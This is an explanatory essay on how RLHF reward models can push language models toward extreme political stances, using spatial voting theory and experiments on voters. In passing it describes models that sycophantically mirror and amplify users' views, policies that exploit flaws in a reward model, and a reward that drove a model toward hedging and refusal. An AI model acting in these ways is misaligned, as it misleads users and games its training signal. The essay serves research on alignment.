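# How rewards that rise with the strength of a stance push language models toward extreme positions

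## How ratings of contested answers become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers that people have written. Next, they show human raters several of the model's answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Answers to contested political questions can't be checked that way, so the training signal has to come from the judgment of a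 human rater or a model standing in for one.

A rater's judgment of a contested answer may depend on which side the answer takes and how firmly. If raters give more credit to stronger statements of their own side, training can push a model toward strong positions. If they prefer answers close to their own views, training pulls the model toward a particular position, which may or may not be mild.

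### One question, five answers

Take the question of whether a government should raise the minimum wage, and five possible answers to it:

| Stance (s) | Answer |
|---|---|
| −1 | No. A raise would destroy jobs, and the government should leave wages alone. |
| −0.5 | Probably not. The risk to jobs seems larger than the gain to low-paid workers. |
| 0 | There are serious arguments on both sides. (The answer sets them out and gives no verdict.) |
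| 0.5 | Probably yes. The gain to low-paid workers seems larger than the risk to jobs. |
| 1 | Yes. A large raise is overdue, and the government should pass it now. |

The sign gives the side, and the distance from 0 gives the strength. Which side is positive is arbitrary. Each rater also has a position on this scale, called the rater position v. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) used a similar scale for Reddit comments, scoring them from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing their wording with that of speeches in the US Congress. The scores had only modest positive correlations with seven other measures of slant, so a text's exact position depends a good deal on who or what measures it.

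The scale records one thing about an answer, the strength and side of its conclusion. People often run this together with three other things.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as inconsistency between matched cases, so a strong stance alone is not a bias. In the paper's example, someone who hates cats but dislikes all other animals just as much has a strong view but is not singling out cats.

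One-sidedness depends on what an answer includes and omits. An answer might give four arguments in favor and none against, then conclude only that "a small raise may be reasonable", perhaps 0.2 on the scale. Another might reach a conclusion at 1 after presenting the evidence on job losses fully and fairly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores stance and one-sidedness separately, as "personal political expression", where the model presents opinions as its own, and "asymmetric coverage", where it emphasizes one perspective or omits others. Coverage can be asymmetric even when every fact is correct and the answer states no conclusion. Phan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same critical request about Christianity and about Islam. The model produced a long catalog of Christianity's harms, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and instead criticized particular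 laws and movements. Either reply might seem acceptable on its own, and the asymmetry is visible only when the two are compared.

Models that score about the same on one measure of balance can score very differently on another. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% of its responses and Llama 4 in 31%. On even-handedness, which compares how well a model helps each side of a dispute, Grok 4 scored 96% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

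A model's lean is its average position over many questions, scored so that positive always means, say, the political right. A model that answers half the questions at 1 and half at −1 has no lean, even though it never gives a balanced answer. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found two models close to this, which voted no on 83 to 94% of Swiss referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler also found that the lean of models changes with the test. Models scored left of center on abstract policy questionnaires but agreed most with centrist parties on concrete referenda.

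A sycophantic answer depends on who is asking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment, but its formal analysis covers only false beliefs. A view on the minimum wage is not simply false, so the closer concept is "perspective sycophancy", the excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, which *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested on ten US political topics. A thoroughly sycophantic model answers a firm supporter with a stance of 1, a firm opponent with −1 and someone in the middle with 0. A model that answers everyone with 1 is extreme but not sycophantic. The two can also occur together, as in "user escalation", another of OpenAI's categories, which covers language that mirrors the user's stance and then amplifies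 it.

### From judgments to scores

Raters can score each answer, say from 1 to 5, or compare answers. Lambert reports that comparison is the common practice. A typical form offers five choices, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early work used eight, with no option for a tie. Developers then usually keep only which answer won and discard how much better it was. Meta used that information in training Llama 2, giving more weight to clear wins, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Raters may also rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had them rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

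A rater's choice shows only which of the offered answers they preferred. A rater who picks mild support over strong opposition might have preferred strong support to both.

Ratings also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that judging which output best fits company policy is a different kind of judgment from choosing the one the annotator prefers. When annotators rate answers about the minimum wage by preference, their own politics can influence the ratings, whereas a company policy of neutrality would require them to set their politics aside.

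To turn wins into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 60% when the gap is 0.4, and about 88% when it is 2. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, because only the gaps matter.

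Suppose that 60% of raters choose mild support over the balanced answer, and 60% choose strong support over mild support. The model then scores each step up the scale about 0.4 higher than the one before. This puts strong support about 0.8 above the balanced answer, and the model predicts that 69% of raters would choose it in a direct comparison, even if no rater ever made that comparison. If 60% instead choose mild support over strong support, mild support scores highest, about 0.4 above each of the other two answers.

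Because developers reduce each comparison to a win or a loss, the size of a gap depends only on how often one answer beats the other, not on how strongly raters prefer it. The gap is therefore larger when a large majority slightly prefers an answer than when a narrow majority strongly prefers it.

A real reward model cannot keep a table of scores, because it has to score text that nobody has rated. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describe the usual construction. Developers take a language model, remove the layer that outputs words and put in one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version the reward for answer y to prompt x is

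r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

where φ is the list of numbers by which the language model represents the prompt and answer together (4,096 of them in the model LLaMA 7B) and w holds a weight for each. Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers minimize the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs.

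None of those 4,096 numbers is labeled "stance". Like any other feature of an answer, stance affects the score to the extent that it helps predict the choices. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, somebody asks who the president of South Africa is. The losing answer names Jacob Zuma. The winning answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, is much longer, and adds a caveat that political positions change. We can't tell from one click which of these differences decided the choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) tested how well ten language models could predict the choices in a well-known Anthropic dataset. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Telling the models about an answer's length, toxicity, relevance to the prompt and whether it was a refusal raised the best score to 0.84. In *Lecture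 8*, which accompanies the RLHF Book, Lambert describes preferences as multidimensional and "squashed into one number".

If firm answers are also clearer, and raters like clarity, reward can rise with the strength of a stance even though no rater cares about strength itself. The opposite can also happen, because balanced answers tend to be longer and raters often favor length. A policy that optimizes the total score responds to all these features together, so the association between strength and reward helps predict where training leads, even when the raters' politics don't cause it. To learn what raters think of strength itself, an experimenter has to hold the other features fixed.

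### From scores to a trained model

A policy, in this literature, is a model's probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. The base policy is that distribution before optimization against the reward. Developers then look for a new policy π that makes the following as large as possible:

average reward under π − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. It is based on the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over answers y drawn from the new policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number η sets the optimization pressure, since a larger η gives the penalty less weight. Developers use a penalty because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human approval, and a policy trained only to raise its reward score can exploit the imperfections.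 Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty.

Suppose the base policy gives the five minimum-wage answers, from strong opposition to strong support, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the reward rises by 0.4 a step, from −0.8 to 0.8. Shifting the probabilities to 5%, 10%, 30%, 30% and 25% raises the average reward from 0 to 0.24, at a KL divergence of 0.16. With η = 1, the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. With η = 0.5, the penalty doubles to 0.32 and exceeds the gain. The best policy can be calculated exactly by reweighting the base policy's answers by the exponential of their reward. The penalty is steepest where the new policy puts a lot of probability on answers the base policy almost never gave. A model that rarely takes strong stances at the start therefore needs a larger reward, or more pressure, to end up taking them often.

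Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to apply the same reward, and it leaves the model unchanged. The system samples N answers from the base policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. N plays the same role as η. According to Shapira and colleagues, larger values of N push the selection deeper into the tail of high rewards. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. Rejection sampling, a similar method, also trains the model on the highest-scoring answers.

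If the reward keeps rising toward strong support, best-of-N returns strong support whenever it appears among the samples. With the base policy above, that happens 10% of the time for one sample, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen. If the reward instead peaks at mild support, best-of-N with sixteen samples returns mild support 97% of the time. Only the reward differs between the two sixteen-sample cases. As in the earlier example, that difference can come solely from whether 60% of raters chose strong support over mild or mild over strong.

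A reward that rises with the strength of a stance is called monotone, or directional, and a reward with a single high point is called single-peaked. A single-peaked reward can still favor an extreme position, because its peak can be at 0.9 as well as at 0. A monotone reward does not guarantee an extreme answer when optimization pressure is low, since sampling four answers from this base policy still returns a milder answer about two times in three.

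Developers can also choose the shape of the reward themselves. Phan and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on an AI judge's scores instead of raters' preferences. The judge placed each answer on a five-point scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the reward was highest at the midpoint and fell off on both sides. On its own, this reward pushed the model toward hedging and refusal, which reliably score near the midpoint. So they multiplied it by a helpfulness score, and on a separate set of prompts they used a reward that depended only on helpfulness and always rose with it.

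## Two ways of judging a position: by side and by distance

Political scientists have long debated two accounts of how voters choose, and these match the two shapes of reward. They disagree about whether someone who mildly favors a higher minimum wage prefers the candidate who also mildly favors it or the candidate who favors it most. In *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2008) counted more than 50 peer-reviewed articles on the question, with data from more than 20 countries, and their experiments found voters of both kinds. The models from that debate apply to rated answers with little change. Below, s and v also stand for the positions of candidates and voters.

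### Judging by distance

The older model goes back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Voters prefer the candidate closest to them, so political scientists call it the proximity model. The usual formula for utility, the value a voter places on a candidate, is

U = −(v − s)².

Utility is highest when s = v, and because the distance is squared, utility falls faster the further the candidate is from the voter. Some researchers use plain distance instead, but Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, say the choice rarely makes much difference in practice.

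Voters have reason to care about distance because it affects the policy they get. Someone who wants government health spending to rise by 5% should expect a better result from a candidate who proposes 6% than from one who proposes 20%. A rater of chatbot answers has no policy to gain, but could care about distance for the sake of accuracy. A rater who thinks a modest raise in the minimum wage is right would consider an answer that calls for a large one immediately to be mistaken.

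### Judging by side and strength

Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, called the traditional theory "seriously flawed". They assumed that most people have only a diffuse preference for a certain direction of policy, which they hold with more or less intensity. Such a voter might feel that low-paid workers deserve more without having any particular wage in mind. The sign of v then gives the voter's side, and its size gives how strongly the voter feels. The formula for this directional model is

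U = v × s.

Utility is positive when the voter and candidate are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. On the voter's own side, it rises without limit as the candidate's stance gets stronger. Each rater's position v is fixed, so for that rater utility is the monotone reward k times s, with v as the slope k.

For a rater at 0.5, the two models score the five minimum-wage answers as follows:

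| Stance (s) | Proximity: −(0.5 − s)² | Directional: 0.5 × s |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.25 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

This rater likes mild support best when judging by distance, and likes strong support and the balanced answer equally. When judging by direction, the rater likes strong support best, as does a rater at 0.01, though that rater's preference is much weaker. A rater at exactly 0 has no directional reason to prefer any of the five answers.

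Lewis and King illustrate the difference with five US senators from the 1990s and a voter slightly to the left of center. The proximity model ranks the centrist Olympia Snowe first for this voter and the liberal Edward Kennedy fourth. The directional model ranks Kennedy first, as it does for every other voter on the liberal side. Both models rank the conservative Jesse Helms last.

According to Tomz and Van Houweling, directional theorists say a mild supporter would want the most intense ally because voters regard intense candidates as more reliable and more committed to the cause. A candidate who promises a raise "when conditions allow," for example, may drop the idea after the election. *Direction and Uncertainty in a Model of Issue Voting* (Macdonald and Rabinowitz, 1993) develops a version of the theory in which each voter has some probability of preferring a given direction and each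 party has some probability of pursuing it.

Probabilities of this kind can lead back to v × s. Suppose a voter at v prefers a raise with probability (1 + v)/2, and a candidate at s pursues one with probability (1 + s)/2. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that voter and candidate agree, minus the chance that they disagree, is exactly v × s. A voter at 0.5 is only 75% likely to want a raise but still does best with a candidate who is certain to pursue one, because any doubt about what the candidate will do makes agreement less likely.

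In that calculation the scale measures certainty, whereas in the proximity model it represents a range of policies. *Political Sophistication and Models of Issue Voting* (1995) describes this as the difference between treating issues as continua of policy options and treating them as simple dichotomies. The minimum-wage answers fit both interpretations, because moving from 0.5 to 1 changes "probably yes" to "yes" and also adds a large raise. A rater who wants a small raise has a reason to mark down the answer at 1, while one who simply wants wages to go up may find the answer at 0.5 timid.

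The two rules pick the same winner in many comparisons. Tomz and Van Houweling prove that they disagree only when the judge's position lies between the neutral point and the midpoint of the two options. If the answers are at 0.5 and 1, the midpoint is 0.75. A rater at 0.9 picks the stronger answer under either rule, but a rater at 0.5 picks it only under the directional rule. Judging by distance can even favor an answer on the other side of the neutral point from the rater. For example, a rater at 0.2 who judges by distance prefers an answer at −0.1, which leans against a raise, to one at 0.8.

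Merrill and Grofman (1998), in *Conceptualizing voter choice for directional and discounting models of two-candidate spatial competition*, also describe a 1979 model by Steven Matthews in which voters consider only which side a position is on. On a single issue, every answer on the rater's side then scores 1, every answer on the other side scores −1, and the balanced answer scores 0. A reward like this would favor taking the rater's side but give no extra credit for a stronger stance. The pull toward extremes in Rabinowitz and Macdonald's model comes entirely from multiplying by strength.

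### The region of acceptability

Taken literally, v × s implies that a mild supporter of a raise would prefer an extreme supporter to any moderate one. Rabinowitz and Macdonald therefore added a "region of acceptability" around the neutral point. Candidates gain support by taking stronger positions within this region, but lose support if they go beyond it.

If the region of acceptable positions ends at 0.8, utility for a rater at 0.5 rises as the stance moves toward 0.8 and drops beyond it. The reward then has a single peak, but the peak is at the region's boundary instead of at the rater's own position. Raters at 0.1 and 0.7 therefore both have their peak at 0.8.

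Merrill and Grofman call the device ad hoc. Nobody estimates the boundary from data, so its location is arbitrary. They also see no justification for a sharp edge, where a candidate suddenly loses support after a small step. What counts as extreme also depends heavily on the voter, since a position that a socialist finds extreme may look ordinary to a right-wing voter, and vice versa. *Political Sophistication and Models of Issue Voting* partly answers this last objection. Directional theory allows the penalty to vary from voter to voter, although empirical work until then had assumed a uniform one.

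Even when the same penalty applies for all voters, some still prefer the more extreme candidate. In a later paper, Macdonald, Rabinowitz and Ola Listhaug gave the example of a penalty of r(|s| − r) for a candidate at position s, beyond a boundary at r. For a voter at distance v from neutral on the same side, each further unit of strength past the boundary adds v to utility and subtracts r, so utility still rises if v is greater than r. Volacu (2012), in *Does Voter Distribution Matter in the Directional Model?*, uses a scale from −5 to 5 with the boundary at 4 and two parties on the same side, at 4 and 5. A voter at 3 on that side gets a utility of 12 from the milder party and 11 from the more extreme one, while a voter at 5 gets 20 and 21.

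Volacu concludes that an extreme position can beat the boundary if enough voters are extreme, contrary to Rabinowitz and Macdonald's claim that the boundary always wins. This is right, but it takes more extreme voters than Volacu's condition requires, because that condition compares only the voters on the parties' own side. Voters on the opposite side also prefer the party at 4, which they find less bad than the party at 5. For the party at 5 to win, more than half of the whole electorate would have to hold positions beyond the boundary on its side.

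### Mixing the two rules

Merrill and Grofman prefer a restraint that grows smoothly with the distance between voter and candidate. Rabinowitz and Macdonald had themselves introduced a mixed model of this kind, and the political scientist Torben Iversen proposed an equivalent one in 1994. If m is the weight on proximity, between 0 and 1, utility is

U = 2(1 − m)vs − m(v − s)².

With m = 1 this is the proximity model. With m = 0 it is the directional model, apart from a factor of 2 that changes nobody's ranking. Multiplying out the square gives

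U = 2vs − 2mvs − mv² + 2mvs − ms² = 2vs − m(v² + s²).

The term mv² is the same for every answer that a given rater sees, so it drops out of comparisons. What remains is 2vs − ms², a directional reward minus a penalty on strength. Its slope is 2v − 2ms, which reaches zero at

s = v/m.

Since m is at most 1, the peak is never milder than the rater's own position. The formula rearranges to −m(s − v/m)² plus a constant, so a mixed rater at v makes the same choices as a pure proximity rater at v/m. A person who judges partly by distance can therefore still reliably prefer answers more extreme than their own view.

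For the rater at 0.5, utility peaks at 1, the strongest answer on the scale, when m = 0.5. When m = 0.25, the peak is at 2, which is off the scale. Utility then rises all the way from −1 to 1, and the rater ranks the five answers exactly as a purely directional rater would. The same happens whenever v is at least as large as m. A rater at 0.1 with m = 0.25 has a peak at 0.4 and appears to judge by distance. A study that sorted these two raters by their rankings would put them in different groups, although they follow the same rule with the same weights.

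Repeated comparisons can show how strongly a rater prefers one position to another, which a ranking leaves out. If these utilities served directly as Bradley-Terry scores, the rater at 0.5 with m = 0.25 would choose mild opposition over strong opposition 67% of the time, but strong support over mild support only 58% of the time. A purely directional rater (m = 0) at the same position would choose the more supportive of any two adjacent positions 62% of the time.

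Merrill and Grofman also give a version in which the restraint depends on distance from the neutral point. They call it centered restraint:

U = 2(1 − m)vs − ms².

It peaks at s = ((1 − m)/m)v. With m = 0.5, the peak is at the rater's own position, as in the proximity model. With m = 0.25, it is at three times the rater's position, or 1.5 for the rater at 0.5. With m = 0.75, it is at a third of the rater's position, or about 0.17. Neither the proximity model nor the mixed model can produce that last case, where a person prefers answers milder than their own opinion. That preference seems plausible for somebody with firm views who still wants measured answers from a chatbot.

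Both restrained models also give the rater at 0 a preference, because the term −ms² makes the balanced answer best for that rater. The KL penalty in training is a similar restraint, but it grows with distance from the base policy rather than from neutral.

### Voters who expect half of what they are promised

There is another reason to support a candidate stronger than yourself, and it requires no taste for intensity at all. Downs had already observed that parties can't do everything they promise, so voters have to estimate what a party would actually do in power. In 1985 Grofman turned this into a model. Voters expect a candidate to move policy only a fraction d of the way from the status quo Q to the promised position:

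expected policy = ds + (1 − d)Q.

Voters who discount campaign promises choose the candidate they expect to deliver the policy closest to what they want. Someone who wants health spending to rise by 5% and expects politicians to deliver half of what they propose should vote for a candidate who proposes 10%.

If the status quo is at the neutral point, utility is −(v − ds)², which peaks at s = v/d. This is the peak of the mixed model with d in place of m. Merrill and Grofman prove that with m = d the two models predict the same choice between any two candidates. A voter who admires conviction and one who calculates what will survive the legislature would then vote identically. Using data on 95 US Senate races, Adams, Bishin and Dow (2003) found in *Representation in Congressional Campaigns* that candidates benefited from taking distinctly non-centrist positions on their state's preferred side,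 but could not tell whether directional voting or discounting was the cause.

The models' predictions differ when the status quo is away from the neutral point. Merrill and Grofman's book *A Unified Theory of Voting* (1999) gives an example on a scale from −4 (liberal) to 4 (conservative). After a long period of conservative government, policy stands at 2. A mildly conservative voter at 1 has to choose between a liberal at −2 and a conservative at 3. The conservative is both closer and on the voter's side, so the proximity and directional models both predict a vote for the conservative. But a voter who expects candidates to deliver less than two-thirds of the change they promise will choose the liberal, who would bring policy back toward 1.

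Discounting may not apply to rating a chatbot's answer, because an answer about the minimum wage doesn't enact a policy that a legislature could water down. A rater who only wants to know whether a raise is a good idea has no reason to ask for a stronger case than they believe. Something like discounting might still occur in some tasks. A union negotiator who asks for a draft of an opening demand may well want it to overshoot, and so may a rater who imagines the answer persuading other people part of the way. Discounting could also work in reverse, since raters who think that companies train chatbots to hedge might read "probably yes" as a firm yes and be satisfied with a weaker statement.

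The argument from commitment is also weaker for chatbots. A chatbot that strongly endorses a raise hasn't committed to fighting for one, and if it is sycophantic it may tell the next user the opposite. Rabinowitz and Macdonald's starting point, a diffuse preference for one's own side, applies more easily, because hearing that side put forcefully can be satisfying even when nothing follows from it. If raters do reward strength in chatbot answers, this satisfaction seems a more likely explanation than strategy. Voters' choices alone can't establish that, because candidates offer them conviction and policy together.

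### Where a candidate should stand

A candidate looking for votes, much like a policy trained for reward, has to find the position that the judges prefer. Judging by side and judging by distance give very different solutions, even for the same electorate.

Suppose the median voter is at 0.2, with half the electorate on either side. Under the proximity model, a candidate at 0.2 who faces a rival at 0.5 wins everyone below the midpoint of 0.35, which is more than half the voters. The same argument applies to a rival at any other position, so in a two-candidate race on one issue, both candidates converge on 0.2.

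Under discounting, candidates do best where their expected policy lands on the median, at s = Q + (M − Q)/d, where M is the median voter's position. Suppose the status quo Q is at 0, the median voter is at 0.2, and voters expect one candidate to deliver 75% of a promise (d = 0.75) and the other 50% (d = 0.5). The candidates then do best at about 0.27 and 0.4. Merrill and Grofman call this moderate divergence. If voters discount both candidates equally, say by half, the two converge again, but at 0.4, twice the median voter's position. The mixed and centered-restraint models give the same kind of result, because voters in those models also behave as if every position were a fixed multiple of the stated one.

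*A Unified Theory of Voting* argues that real parties mostly fit a pattern of "moderate extremism", with platforms that are distinct but not as far apart as possible. Discounting explains only part of that pattern. In the example, both candidates are on the same side of the status quo, whereas Democrats and Republicans usually want to move policy in opposite directions. The book's full model also includes party loyalty, which can move candidates outward, toward their own supporters.

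Under the unrestrained directional model, candidates move to an extreme. With the median at 0.2, more than half the voters are on the positive side, and they all prefer a candidate at 1 to anyone milder. The same would be true with the median at 0.01. If the median then moved to −0.01, the winning position would jump from 1 to −1, while under the proximity model it would move by only 0.02. A region of acceptability makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it, since the winning position still moves from one boundary to the other.

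Which extreme wins depends on where the neutral point lies relative to the voters. Merrill, Grofman and Feld (1999), in *Nash equilibrium strategies in directional models of two-candidate spatial competition*, studied elections with two issues, using Matthews's model and Rabinowitz and Macdonald's model with a boundary. From most starting points, they found a direction of change that no other direction can beat, and it leads toward the center of the electorate. Directional voters can therefore pull policy back from a lopsided starting point, although nothing in their rule makes a candidate stop at the center. Which rated answer scores highest likewise depends on what raters regard as neutral. If they treat mild opposition to a raise, at −0.5, as neutral, even a rater at −0.2 counts as a supporter and gives the highest score to the answer at 1.

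## Which rule people use when they judge positions and answers

Through the 1990s, political scientists tested the two rules on election surveys, and supporters of each rule kept finding evidence for it, sometimes in the same data. Later experiments were more conclusive. They suggest that most people judge political positions mainly by distance, while a minority prefers the stronger candidate on its own side. The size of that minority depends on how the experimenter describes the positions. There is much less evidence about how people judge chatbot answers.

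### Why surveys could not settle it

To find out why the two camps disagreed, Lewis and King took a dataset that both had used, the 1989 Norwegian Election Study. Its respondents placed themselves and seven parties on six issues, and scored each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Lewis and King fitted an equation that contains both rules as special cases:

rating = α − β_v v² − β_c s² + 2β₂vs.

If voters judge by direction, only the last term matters, so β_v and β_c should be zero. If they judge by distance, all three βs should be equal, because that is what multiplying out −(v − s)² gives. The estimates fitted neither rule. β_v was close to zero on most issues, while β_c and β₂ were mostly positive.

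The term in v² is the same for every party a given voter rates, so it doesn't affect the voter's favorite position, which is (β₂/β_c) × v. On the general left-right scale, where β₂ was estimated at 0.64 and β_c at 0.32, that is twice the voter's own position. On immigration it is about half, and on health β_c was negative, so there is no favorite position. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the same voters wanted parties more extreme than themselves on some issues and milder ones on others.

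Both camps adjusted such estimates for possible bias. Defenders of directional theory worried that voters place the parties they like close to themselves, which would make the proximity model look more accurate than it is. They replaced each voter's placement of a party with the average placement, and added a constant for each party to allow for things like scandals. The directional model then explained 36% of the variation in ratings and the proximity model 29%. The political scientist Anders Westholm, who defended proximity, worried that a score of 70 from one person might not mean the same as a 70 from another. He added a constant for each voter, and the proximity model then did better, by 47% to 43%.

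Each correction also removes the strongest evidence against the theory it helps. If a party has a single position and its own constant, the term β_c s² is the same for everyone who rates that party, so the constant absorbs it and nobody can tell whether voters penalize strength. A constant for each voter likewise absorbs β_v v², the term the proximity model got wrong. Lewis and King thought both worries were legitimate, but the data were too limited to address both at once. Ratings of chatbot answers pose a similar problem when the firmer answers are also clearer.

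Surveys also rarely include cases where the rules disagree. Tomz and Van Houweling counted 196 ways to arrange a voter and two candidates on the usual seven-point scale. Only eight pair a more intense candidate with a less intense one who is closer to the voter. In six of those, a candidate stands at the end of the scale, where a directional theorist can always say that the candidate has left the region of acceptability. In the other two, which are mirror images, the voter and one candidate are both one step from the middle, and the other candidate is one step further out in the same direction.

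### Assigning the positions by experiment

Tomz and Van Houweling got around both problems by inventing the candidates. In 2005 and 2006 a nationally representative sample of US adults placed themselves on a scale from −5 to 5 for federal health care policy. Each respondent then chose between candidates "A" and "B", whose positions on the same scale the researchers had picked in light of the respondent's own answer. The respondent knew nothing else about them. Last came a question about where current policy stood, which the researchers needed in order to detect discounting. This gave 1,045 informative cases of three kinds:

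| Rules that favor the second candidate | Cases | Chose that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 15.5% |
| Directional only | 261 | 25.7% |
| Directional and discounting | 320 | 44.7% |

The first row shows how often people chose a candidate who fits none of the rules, so Tomz and Van Houweling treated its 15.5% as the rate of mistakes. The second row includes directional voters who chose as they intended and other voters who chose by mistake. If D is the share of directional voters and e is the rate of mistakes, the row should equal D(1 − e) + (1 − D)e. Setting this to 25.7% gives D = 14.7%. The increase from the second row to the third gives a 27.6% share for discounting, which leaves 57.7% for plain proximity.

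A reward model would be fitted to raters' uncorrected choices. If 25.7% of raters pick the stronger answer over the closer one, the Bradley-Terry model scores the closer answer about 1.1 higher. This makes the reward clearly single-peaked for raters in this range of positions. People who discount positions may not discount chatbot answers. If they judged those answers by plain distance instead, about 85% of raters would be using plain distance, but nobody has checked whether they do.

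The shares are based on people's choices, and people who reason differently can make the same choices. A voter who mixes the two rules may appear to use the directional rule for one pair of candidates and the proximity rule for the next. Tomz and Van Houweling acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a population of such voters from one in which each voter uses a single rule. If people do mix the rules, 14.7% is a lower bound on the share who use the directional rule at least in part.

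The directional share was 25.2% among strong partisans and 2.9% among independents, and it was about twice as high among people without a college degree as among graduates. A company's choice of raters could therefore affect the shape of its reward.

### Later tests

*Direction Versus Proximity* (2009) applied the experimental approach to two new policy areas, including military spending. Artiga González and Granic (2019), in *Spatial Voting Meets Spatial Policy Positions*, summarize the experiments of that decade as showing that proximity outweighs other considerations, though how much depends on the policy domain. However, Knight, Li and Woodworth (2017), in *It's My Party and I'll Vote How I Want to*, report experimental evidence of directional voting in two-candidate elections.

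Artiga González and Granic's own experiment most resembles rating chatbot answers, because its participants had to work out positions from text. About 400 Americans read five short policy statements from each of three candidates, one on the left, one in the center and one on the right of economic policy, and rated all three candidates. The researchers then removed each participant's favorite and asked for a vote between the other two. Between 70% and 79% voted for the candidate closer to their own views, depending on the version of the experiment and the method of scoring the texts.

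This is weaker support for proximity than it seems, because the design hardly tests proximity against direction. The two outer candidates stood at equal distances from the center, so the nearer one was always also the one on the participant's side. If a participant slightly right of center judges by distance, their favorite is the centrist. Once the centrist is removed, they would pick the right-wing candidate under either rule. If they judge by direction instead, the right-wing candidate is their favorite and is removed, and they would then pick the centrist under either rule. The vote separates the rules only for people whose first ratings followed neither.

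The experiment shows that people can read a position off a text. On an 11-point scale, participants' average placements of the three candidates differed by a mean of 0.34 points from the calculated positions. The largest error was for the centrist candidate, whom participants placed slightly to the left, at 4.3 instead of 5. If people misplace balanced text in the same way, a neutral answer may not look neutral to raters.

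Surveys are now large enough to provide many cases in which the rules predict different choices. *Conditions of proximity and directional voting* (Tiemann, 2022) used data from 163 parliamentary elections in 53 countries. Among voters whose choice fitted at least one of the rules, 35.8% made a choice that fitted only proximity, 20.9% one that fitted only the directional rule, and 43.3% one that fitted both. Of the choices that fitted only one rule, 63% fitted proximity and 37% the directional rule. The directional share is probably too high, because a voter who backs a more intense party for its leader also counts as directional, and the paper does not correct for mistakes.

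Tiemann also estimated that the probability of a directional vote rises from about 15% for parties whose position is clear to almost 50% for those whose position voters agree on least, and from under 20% to almost 40% as party systems become more polarized. Less educated voters were more directional, as in the health care experiment. But Tiemann found that people who identify with a party were less likely to cast a directional vote, which conflicts with that experiment. This may be because Tiemann relied on voters' own placements of the parties, and loyal supporters may put their party close to themselves, whereas Tomz and Van Houweling assigned the positions.

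### The same issue on two scales

Jenke (2018), in *Explorations of Heterogeneity in Models of Voter Choice*, suspected that people don't have a fixed rule for judging positions. In an experiment with 508 Americans, she showed one group nine minimum wage policies, from no minimum wage to $16 an hour in steps of $2. The other group saw only the two end points, and said which they favored and how strongly.

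Both groups then chose between two candidates. On the policy scale, someone who wanted $12 would choose between candidates who wanted $14 and $16. On the intensity scale, someone who favored $16 "somewhat intensely" would choose between candidates who favored it "quite intensely" and "very intensely". The more extreme candidate won 23% of the choices on the policy scale and 40% on the intensity scale. If these people made mistakes as often as those in the health care experiment, the shares without mistakes would be about 11% and 35%. Political knowledge made no difference, and Jenke found the same pattern in a second sample.

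Jenke concludes that the wording primes people to think in one way or the other. A simpler explanation is that the groups were judging different things. Another $2 an hour is a different policy, with its own costs, while a candidate who feels more strongly about $16 still wants $16. Either explanation matters for chatbots, because a chatbot can make an answer stronger by advocating a larger change or by expressing more conviction, and raters may well resist added conviction less. Even on the intensity scale, though, 60% chose the milder candidate.

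Tomz and Van Houweling suggested that directional voting could be more common on issues that some people see as a simple choice between right and wrong. In a separate survey on moral conviction, Jenke asked people to rate policies on abortion and the minimum wage at various distances from their own view. Ratings fell faster with distance among people who said their opinion was closely tied to their beliefs about right and wrong. For the minimum wage, she estimated that people with the strongest moral conviction rated a policy two steps from their own view about 21 points lower out of 100 than a policy one step away. The difference was about 12 points among those with the weakest conviction.

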